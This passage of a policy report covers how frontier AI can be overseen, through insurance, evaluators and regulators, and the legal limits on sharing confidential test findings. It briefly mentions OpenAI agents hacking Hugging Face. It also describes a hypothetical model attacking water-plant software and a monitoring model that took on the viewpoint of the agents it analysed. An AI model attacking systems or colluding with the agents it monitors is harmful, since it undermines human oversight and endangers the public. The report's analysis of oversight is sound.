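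American politicians became involved after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate about the incident later that month. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports a separate inquiry by the Republican senator. According to Representative Lieu's office, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The White House has relied on promises. Companies that signed its Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic.

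A public body could also read what Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. The EU AI Office may not need to wait for Congress, since it can already demand documents from providers to check their compliance with the AI Act. If it could justify requesting the unredacted assessment, its staff could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything that would help Anthropic's rivals, though they would need help from an expert other than METR.

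## Insurers as overseers of AI risk

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money when they happen, so it has more reason to want the developer to be careful than an auditor who depends on the developer's fees. Some legal scholars therefore think insurers could do part of a regulator's work. The idea works best for losses that are common and fairly small, and much less well for the catastrophes that frontier models might cause. In late 2026, many insurers were excluding AI from their policies instead of overseeing it.

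### How an insurer regulates

A company buys liability insurance to pay what it may owe to people it harms. The insurer can influence the company's conduct in several ways:

- It can charge a careless company a higher premium, the yearly price of cover.
- It can make cover conditional on particular safeguards, and reject a claim if the company dropped them.
- It can inspect the company before selling a policy and again while the policy runs.
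- It can compare claims from many companies and learn which safeguards prevent losses.
- It can refuse cover altogether.

Refusal would hurt an AI developer, because business customers practically require general liability and cyber insurance, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

Cyber insurance is the usual model for insuring AI. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making it normal for businesses to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Companies that apply for cyber cover now fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards and pay less if the answers are good, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. But a questionnaire is a weak check. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that applicants often answer wrongly, by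 mistake or on purpose.

### Does insurance reduce harm?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments because they are better at collecting and using information. To sell a policy, an insurer has to estimate how likely harm is and which precautions are worth their cost. To settle a claim, it has to find out what happened and who caused it. A regulator does similar work, but an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. Regulators are not paid for performance, as a condensed version of the paper published by the Cato Institute points out.

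Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do about safety only limits the carelessness that insurance itself creates, and seldom makes anyone safer than they would have been without a policy.

Competition can discourage insurers from paying to teach clients how to prevent accidents, because a rival can offer those safer clients a lower price without having paid for the teaching. Trout adds that critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Hiding information can be profitable when the law holds companies liable only for negligence, since a good courtroom defence then reduces claims as effectively as a safer product.

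Neither side denies that insurers sometimes reduce harm. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. Members share the savings from fewer accidents and can pressure each other. Even the sceptics accept that an insurer that specialises in one industry can be effective. This favours the new specialist AI insurers over the large general ones that now carry most of the risk, though Trout works for one of the specialists, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

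### Why the incentive weakens for catastrophes

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $5 million of expected loss a year, so society should want the developer to buy it.

But if the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer only $500,000 a year (0.0005 × $1 billion). The insurer would not pay $3 million for it, or offer a discount large enough to persuade the developer to pay for it.

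| Most the insurer will pay | Insurer's expected yearly saving | Does it justify a $3 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $150,000 | No |
| $1 billion | $500,000 | No |
| $2 billion | $1 million | No |
| $6 billion | $3 million | Only just |
| $10 billion | $5 million | Yes |

The insurer could still require the safeguard as a condition of cover and leave the developer to pay for it. A rival could then offer the same cover without the condition. The rival would have to charge about $500,000 more for the extra risk, but the developer would still save $2.5 million by switching.

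The developer's incentive to buy the safeguard also depends on how much money it has to lose. If it could pay the remaining $9 billion, and expected a court to make it do so, the safeguard would save it $4.5 million and it would buy the safeguard without an insurer's encouragement. If it had only $1 billion to lose, the safeguard would save the developer and the insurer $1 million between them, and neither would buy it. Trout thinks that the technology giants could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, but that smaller developers might not.

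The example also generously assumes that the insurer knows the chance of a catastrophe. Insurers usually work from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with a rare danger once they have recognised it, as they did with nuclear accidents. They did badly with terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they had barely considered it.

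### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers at first refused to cover American nuclear power plants. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which made reactor operators strictly liable and shared out the cost of an accident, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Trout and colleagues describe three layers:

1. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million.
2. The nuclear industry collectively pays roughly the next $13 billion.
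3. The government covers losses above that.

The second layer gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The Paris Convention, which covers several European countries, also has three layers, but they guarantee only €1.5 billion in total.

American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear risks very accurately, despite having few accidents to learn from.

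After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect each plant and gives it a safety rating. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers those ratings when it sets premiums. A plant with a poor rating therefore pays more, and the insurer doesn't have to repeat the inspection. An AI insurer could use an independent evaluator's results in the same way.

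AI shares some of the conditions behind nuclear mutual insurance. There are few frontier developers, and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all, so they have a common interest in each other's safety. But the nuclear mutual mainly insures operators' own losses, such as a damaged reactor or a long shutdown, and an operator wants to protect a plant worth billions whether or not anyone sues. If an AI model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the developer's computers would be undamaged.

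Nuclear operators also hardly competed, because each mostly served its own region. AI developers are fierce rivals and would be reluctant to let a jointly owned inspector see their research. Reactors change much more slowly than AI models. It is easier to recognise a nuclear accident than to define an "AI incident", a difficulty that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises.

The nuclear industry's private inspectors also worked alongside a public regulator that could shut down a plant. The precedent is therefore good evidence that insurance can strengthen public regulation of a dangerous technology, but not that insurance can replace it.

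### From silent cover to exclusions

Most insurance for AI accidents still comes from policies that never mention AI. A general liability policy may cover an injury that an AI agent causes because nothing in the policy excludes it. Insurers call this silent cover. They usually haven't charged for the risk and cannot easily tell how much of it they hold. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

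Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described the trend in August. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

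The change is uneven. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not address AI and that the market had no clear standard. The standard exclusion defines generative AI as almost any trained system that can create content, so it applies to a program that drafts emails much as it does to an agent that moves money. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers are paid to arrange cover, but Doyle's point is sound because companies increasingly use AI in ordinary work and a court may struggle to decide whether it caused a loss.

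Trout and colleagues consider exclusions a healthy correction, because an insurer must notice a risk before it can price it. But an exclusion also lets an insurer, like any voluntary intermediary, withdraw from overseeing AI. An insurer that excludes AI has no further reason to inspect it or learn from its failures.

### Policies tied to a standard

A few firms sell policies that cover AI explicitly, with limits up to $50 million. These policies may cover false answers, leaked data or copyright claims. Trout lists AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups in this market.

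AIUC also maintains a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. To earn a certificate, a company must have specific safeguards and reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators run every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. By comparison, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no scores, and its next revision may take years. An insurer can learn more from AIUC-1's test results than from a certificate for good management. The comparison comes from a paper whose lead author works for AIUC, though the paper discloses this and also criticises AIUC-1 as rigid and burdensome.

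American fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and governments later wrote some of its standards into building codes. The insurers had good reason to want strict tests because they paid for fire damage. Some firms that specialize in AI insurance sell policies on behalf of a larger insurer, which bears the losses. If such a firm writes the standard but has little of its own money at risk, its incentives are closer to those of a paid auditor than to those of the fire insurers.

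The larger limitation is that AIUC-1 covers companies that build or use AI agents but has no controls for the developers of the underlying models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of those models for now, because three developers supply over 80% of the business market and a single fault could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. This advice is prudent for insurers, but it means that the present market puts pressure on companies that use AI, such as an airline with a chatbot, and very little on the developers of the models they rely on.

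### What frontier developers hold

OpenAI has secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in the same article that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers. Even if the $300 million figure is right, OpenAI's insurers would save only $150,000 a year from the safeguard in the example.

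Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance had also not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the settlement shows that a developer can already lose more than its insurance will pay.

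Developers' insurance policies probably exclude many catastrophes. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### Should insurance be compulsory?

Trout compares two ways to require AI companies to carry insurance. Under the first, many companies would need perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects this to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive has no independent reason to demand more caution than its parent wants.

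He prefers to require only the few most advanced developers to each carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that is not the developer's own captive. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit, so a $300 million policy could cost $18–30 million a year. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover above about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers did not.

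A $2 billion limit alone does not solve the problem in the example, since the insurer would still save only $1 million from a $3 million safeguard. A single insurer for the whole industry could solve it. If the $3 million funded research that halved the risk at five similar developers, the insurer would save $5 million. Developers also could not escape its conditions by switching insurers.

A sole private insurer would have great power over who may build frontier models. If it were a mutual, it would also belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain. Trout concedes that under a negligence rule, a sole insurer might even prefer to keep industry standards low, because courts tend to judge a company by what others in its industry do. A public body would therefore need enough experts of its own to supervise such an insurer closely.

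Requiring developers to insure against catastrophes is still worth considering, because they have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily and existing policies provide so little of it. But if no insurer would sell the required cover, the law would in effect ban frontier development. The mutual or pool should therefore exist before the requirement takes effect.

### What a public body can do

Governments can help insurers without requiring anyone to buy insurance. Pooling incident data would be an easy first step, and it would help because each insurer sees only its own clients' claims. Trout and colleagues suggest that NIST run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. In medicine, researchers who pooled malpractice claims developed better practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. Companies may not volunteer their worst incidents for fear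 of lawsuits, so the paper also recommends compulsory disclosure of severe ones. Governments could also share summary scores from classified tests, which no private evaluator could produce.

When insurers ask regulators to approve AI exclusions, regulators could also require them to report separately how much AI cover they sell, as they already do for cyber insurance, and set a date by which every policy must state whether it covers AI. Some insurers would probably respond with more exclusions, but businesses would at least know that they lacked cover. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the loss of cover could hold back the use of AI, and proposes four policy changes to build a stronger market.

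Liability rules matter more than any of these measures, since a liability insurer loses nothing from harm that its client doesn't have to pay for. Trout favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, which would make it harder for insurers to save money by winning in court. Legal protection for developers that pass an outside check would weaken insurers' interest in safety. The EU has moved away from stronger liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and, according to Tech Policy Press, the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

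A public backstop, in which the government promises to pay for losses above a set amount, can persuade private insurers to cover the losses below it. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so suddenly that airlines stopped flying and major building projects halted, because loans and contracts required insurance. Congress created a federal backstop, and insurers returned. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has earned the government a modest net revenue.

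An AI backstop should therefore charge developers for the protection and require safeguards in return. Without a backstop, a government would probably still have to help the victims of a very large disaster, and might rescue the developer too, but it would have lost its chance to demand payment or safeguards beforehand.

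## Why overseers cannot freely share confidential model information

Evaluators, regulators and insurers each learn things about frontier models that the others could use but that they often cannot share. Contracts, secrecy laws, export controls and security classification each block some of this sharing. But part of the secrecy is the developer's choice, because a developer could lift many of the restrictions by consenting to disclosure.

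An imagined finding shows how this works. Suppose an American developer discovers that an unreleased model can break into the control software of a water plant, without human help, in three attempts out of ten. The developer now has four things that other people might want:

- the conclusion, which fits in a sentence;
- the method and scores, which another tester needs to check the result;
- the transcripts, which record each successful attack step by step;
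- the model, whose weights would let a thief repeat the attacks at will.

Very few people need the transcripts of a test. A water company mainly needs the conclusion and advice on what to fix, while an evaluator who wants to repeat the test needs the method and access to the model.

### From the developer to a private evaluator

Before showing the finding to an evaluator, the developer will normally ask for a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A contract might let the evaluator publish its conclusion once the model is released, or it might let the developer veto any sentence. Readers of the evaluator's report cannot tell which terms applied unless the evaluator is free to disclose them.

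Trade-secret law gives developers a legitimate reason to require confidentiality agreements. In the United States, the EU and Britain, it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, but only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that emailed its training methods to evaluators without any agreement could lose the right to sue a rival that obtained them.

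A company can take reasonable steps to protect a secret and still share it, and it normally keeps its legal protection if the recipient is under a duty of confidence. Trade-secret law therefore explains why developers insist on confidentiality agreements, but not why one would refuse evaluators any access. It is also a weak reason for suppressing the conclusion, since a rival could copy very little from one sentence about water plants.

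American law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to an official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection would not help the evaluator much, because developing a model that can attack a water plant is not in itself illegal.

### From the evaluator to the British institute

If the developer agrees, the evaluator can send the finding to the UK AI Security Institute. English law has long protected information received in confidence, and regulations from 2018 add a definition of trade secrets much like the EU's. The institute is part of a government department, so anyone can ask for the file under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials can refuse to release what a company gave them in confidence. They can also refuse if release would harm commercial interests or national security, but in those cases they must weigh the public interest.

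The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties for officials who make certain damaging disclosures, including disclosures of information that another state supplied in confidence. Together these rules make it fairly safe to send the institute confidential information, but they also make it harder for the institute to warn anyone else.

American export controls are a less predictable obstacle. They cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department went further and treated access to a model as an export. According to Reuters (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Yet the licence requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including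 allied governments' testers and the foreign staff of American evaluators.

The government's past advice supported Rozenshtein's doubts about the legal basis. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on these opinions for the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred.

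The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions, a practice called distillation. But a determined engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rule on releasing source code to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes that version. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that distillation should count for more than this kind of reconstruction.

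An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A week later the department withdrew the licence requirement (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The withdrawal left open whether the department had been entitled to impose the requirement.

Even the status of weights is unclear. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of advanced models. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference would matter to a developer's lawyers because officials can start enforcing an existing rule much faster than they can write a new one.

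Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model might count as "technology" if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. A transcript containing a working attack could then need a licence even if the model did not. The American rules on hacking tools already exempt some information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. A similar exemption for safety tests by allied governments would remove much of the doubt about whether these transcripts need a licence.

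### From the developer to the American centre

The developer may also give the finding to the US testing centre, whose staff are subject to the Trade Secrets Act. The Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets and similar business information unless another law authorises them to. An employee who breaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. A scientist at the centre who thinks a water company should see the scores therefore has strong personal reasons not to share them without the developer's permission.

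The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request federal records, but its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by ruling that a company need not show substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least where the owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The exemption only permits officials to withhold this information, but the Trade Secrets Act forbids them to release most of it.

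Classification is stricter still, but the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The developer's own result is not classified merely because it is alarming. If the NSA ran its classified hacking benchmark on the model and reached the same conclusion, it could classify its own result. The developer could still discuss the weakness openly, but an official who knew both results would be wary of confirming either. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it.

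American officials might want to share the finding with Britain or the EU. Conner lists as an open question whether the government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A company that has not seen the framework cannot know whether sharing a model this way would offend the White House.

### From the developer to the EU AI Office and a national authority

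Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties also impose a duty of professional secrecy, which continues after an official leaves the job.

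Article 78 still allows European authorities to exchange information with each other and issue warnings. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. There is no public sign of such an arrangement with Britain or the United States for model tests. Even if there were one, a cautious lawyer could doubt that the British institute or the American centre qualifies, because neither regulates anybody.

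Suppose a national authority is investigating software that helps run a city's water supply and is built on the same model. The company selling the software may not know about the finding. If the authority cannot complete its investigation without information about the model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The authority therefore has to know that it is missing information before it can ask. The AI Office's scientific panel has a similar difficulty, since only three of its 60 members would normally read a company's documents.

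### Rivals, investors and the public

A rival's model might have the same weakness, so the developer has good reason to warn other companies. Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate prices, output or product plans, but a warning does not do this. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

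If the developer also told its rivals that it was delaying its launch by three months, and they agreed to delay theirs too, the companies would have agreed to limit supply. Good motives might not be a defence. The developer can avoid most of this risk by describing the attack without mentioning the launch date.

Securities law matters for publicly traded developers, such as Google and Microsoft, because news that an important model was too dangerous to sell could move their share prices. Evaluators and officials who learn such news in confidence may not trade on it or tip off friends, and American rules restrict the company from telling favoured investors before everyone else. But securities law does not stop a company from sharing the news with a regulator, or with an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential.

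The developer could publish its conclusion immediately. It has much stronger reasons to keep the transcripts private than the conclusion, because attackers could use them against any plant that had not yet repaired its software.

### Who can lift each restriction

| Restriction | What it stops | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | An evaluator passing on what the contract covers | The developer |
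| Trade-secret law | Disclosure without the owner's permission | The developer |
| Officials' duties of secrecy in the US, UK and EU | Officials revealing a company's confidential information | Usually the developer, or a law that authorises disclosure |
| Freedom-of-information exemptions | Nothing by themselves; they let officials refuse a request | Officials, unless another rule forbids release |
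| Export controls | Sending controlled items or technology to foreigners without a licence | The US government, for American models |
| Classification | Telling people who lack clearance or a need to know | The government that classified the information |
| Competition law | Rivals coordinating their commercial plans | Usually nobody, so companies must narrow what they discuss |
| Securities law | Trading on market-moving secrets, or favouring some investors | The company, by publishing the news |

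The developer's consent would be enough to publish most of the imagined finding. When a developer tells an evaluator that its lawyers will not allow publication, publication may be illegal, but more often the company would rather not run the risk. Evaluators should therefore ask which rule applies.

Governments may also want models withheld from foreign testers, whether or not the law requires it. Export-control law can forbid a developer to show a model to British testers. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute, but this request was not a legal ban. The Straits Times reported that the White House had reversed it by October.

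The two kinds of reason are hard to separate completely, because people avoid sharing when they are unsure what the law allows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, says that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a commercial disadvantage. Clearer law would ease some of that fear, but a developer worried mainly about embarrassment would still find a reason to refuse.

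### Theft, clearances and incompatible systems

A model's weights are a computer file, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Every organisation that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from. Developers therefore prefer evaluators to use a model on the developer's own servers, which is sensible as long as the evaluators can still do the tests they need.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who hold a secret. If each reader of the transcripts independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak among *n* readers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 3% for three readers and about 45% for all 60 members of the EU's scientific panel. The independence assumption is crude, since a single weak computer system could expose everyone's copy at once, but the calculation is still a good reason to keep groups of readers small. The conclusion would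 be of little use to an attacker, so the risk of leaks is a weak reason to withhold it from everyone else.

Security clearance requirements exclude some of the people best able to interpret a finding. Clearances take time to obtain and usually depend on nationality, while AI researchers come from many countries. An official with a clearance may therefore be unable to describe a problem to the expert who could solve it.

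Computer systems are also often incompatible. Governments keep classified networks apart from the commercial cloud, where frontier models run. Even an unclassified score may be hard to use elsewhere, because three successes in ten attempts could mean something different if another tester gave the model more time or better tools. The institute's free Inspect software makes tests easier to repeat, but the recipient still needs the exact settings.

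### What the international network exchanges

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of testing institutes, began in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its ten members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, links the new name to a refocus on the science of evaluation.

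The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The last was the exercise on AI agents for which Kenyan researchers built tasks. It covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) explains that the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. AISI lists all ten members except the United States as participants.

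The stated aim was to agree on better ways of testing agents. The American centre has since hosted members in San Diego, in December 2025, to discuss good practice in automated evaluation, and the network released its first shared document on best practice in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. This work does not require developers' confidential information. There is no public evidence that the network circulates confidential findings about unreleased models, and it is unlikely to do so, because a developer would have to trust ten different sets of secrecy rules.

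National interests also limit what members will share. NIST (2026) says that the American centre will use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for rigorous measurement.

Smaller groups can share more. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, with the companies' consent, and published the results. In the water-plant case, the wider network could help members design a common test of attacks on industrial software, but it would be a poor channel for sharing the transcripts.

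### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The developers have their own channel for sharing safety information, a voluntary agreement that all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The signatories are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope.

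The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The water-plant finding belongs in the last group. Recipients may use what they learn for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they could test their own models for the same ability but could not use the finding to build a better hacking product. This restriction protects the developer's investment and makes the exchange easier to defend under competition law.

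According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop datasets and guidance for handling prompts that could have harmless or harmful uses. These competitors are therefore sharing much more than methods. But the evidence that this sharing is beneficial comes from the forum itself, which has not published the full agreement or figures on how often members share and what they withhold.

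Governments remain outside the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), the forum said it was still exploring how to share appropriate information with governments. It also warned against rules under which taking part in voluntary sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

The warning has some merit, because companies will disclose fewer near misses if each disclosure starts an investigation. But a developer should not be able to avoid a reporting duty by telling its rivals first. The law could provide that sharing a finding neither creates a duty to report it nor satisfies an existing one.

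### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent disclosure followed part of this route. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not identify the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

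Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. He said questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

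The sharing was quite successful, since the British agency received enough information to vouch publicly for the conclusion while the method stayed secret. But the exchange was between security agencies that have shared secrets for decades. Nothing public suggests that the information passed through the two countries' AI testing bodies or the international network, and there is no public record of whether the EU AI Office received a briefing. Governments without a similar relationship with Washington may have had to rely on press statements.

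Those statements were confusing. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to newer standards. The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, so anyone who had known a week earlier could have made a lot of money.

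Secrecy also makes the official advice hard to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. Outsiders cannot tell whether Britain saw less alarming evidence or judged the same evidence differently. The agencies could have reduced the confusion without revealing anything about the method by agreeing on one short public explanation before anyone spoke.

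### Ways to share more

On-site access protects secrets well because the evidence never leaves the developer's building. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team might see the most sensitive material, under an especially strict agreement. But on-site access also makes the evaluator dependent on the developer, which controls the building and may restrict what the evaluator copies, as the Illinois audit law allows.

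More than 100 researchers and other signatories tried to limit this dependence in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, their findings, the kind of access they had and the terms they accepted. Publishing the terms would burden developers very little. If the terms had been published for METR's assessment of Anthropic, readers would have known in advance how much the company could redact.

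Secure remote computation could let an evaluator test a model that it never holds. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer loads an encrypted model into a sealed part of a computer, and the evaluator loads encrypted tests.
2. The hardware gives both sides proof of which program it is running.
3. The program runs the tests on the model.
4. Only the results that both sides agreed on in advance leave the computer.

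The developer keeps its weights private, and the evaluator keeps its questions private so that the developer cannot train the next model to answer them. This would suit a fixed test repeated on many models much better than an investigation, because investigators often discover what they need only after they have started looking, as METR's team did at OpenAI. The hardware may also have flaws. There is little public evidence yet of how well the method works for a full assessment of a frontier model.

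Brundage and colleagues also mention using AI systems to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This approach calls for caution because, in METR's experience at OpenAI, the model that analysed the agents' records often adopted the agents' point of view.

A public report can state the conclusion, while a confidential annex gives a regulator the scores and enough of the evidence to check them. This requires no new technology. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The main drawbacks are that the regulator becomes a target for thieves and that companies will be tempted to move anything embarrassing into the annex. A public list describing the annex's contents in general terms would make such moves easier to notice.

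Researchers need legal protection when a developer refuses consent. Brundage and colleagues favour targeted safe harbours, which would shield good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practices. The EU already applies its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. These rules can cover contractors as well as employees, and a company cannot remove the protection by contract.

But the European rules, like the American protection for people who reveal trade secrets, concern breaches of the law. An evaluator who finds that a model has a lawful but very dangerous ability may have no protected way to report it. Legislators could allow anyone with access to report a serious danger, in confidence, to a named public official. Some reports would be mistaken, but a confidential report to one office would do a developer little damage.

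Public bodies also need a way to share information with each other. Securities regulators have a useful model in a 2002 multilateral memorandum, which more than 120 of them have signed. A regulator that requests information from another must explain why it needs it and may use it only for the permitted purposes. The memorandum does not override national secrecy laws, so applicants must show before they join that their own law lets them both share information and protect it.

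AI institutes could copy the idea, but it would take time. The AI Office would need a partner that counts as a regulator under Article 78, and the American centre would need either developers' consent or legal authority to send their information abroad. An agreement between Britain, the United States and the EU would be easier to reach than one among all ten members of the network. It could begin by covering conclusions and scores, but not transcripts or weights. Even this would depend on the White House, which could ask companies not to cooperate.

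### Whom does secrecy protect?

Critics can object that confidentiality mostly protects developers. Developers choose the evaluators, write the agreements and decide what to redact. Outsiders often cannot tell whether redactions, such as Anthropic's, were made for security or commercial reasons. The objection is especially strong when a developer withholds a conclusion it could lawfully publish.

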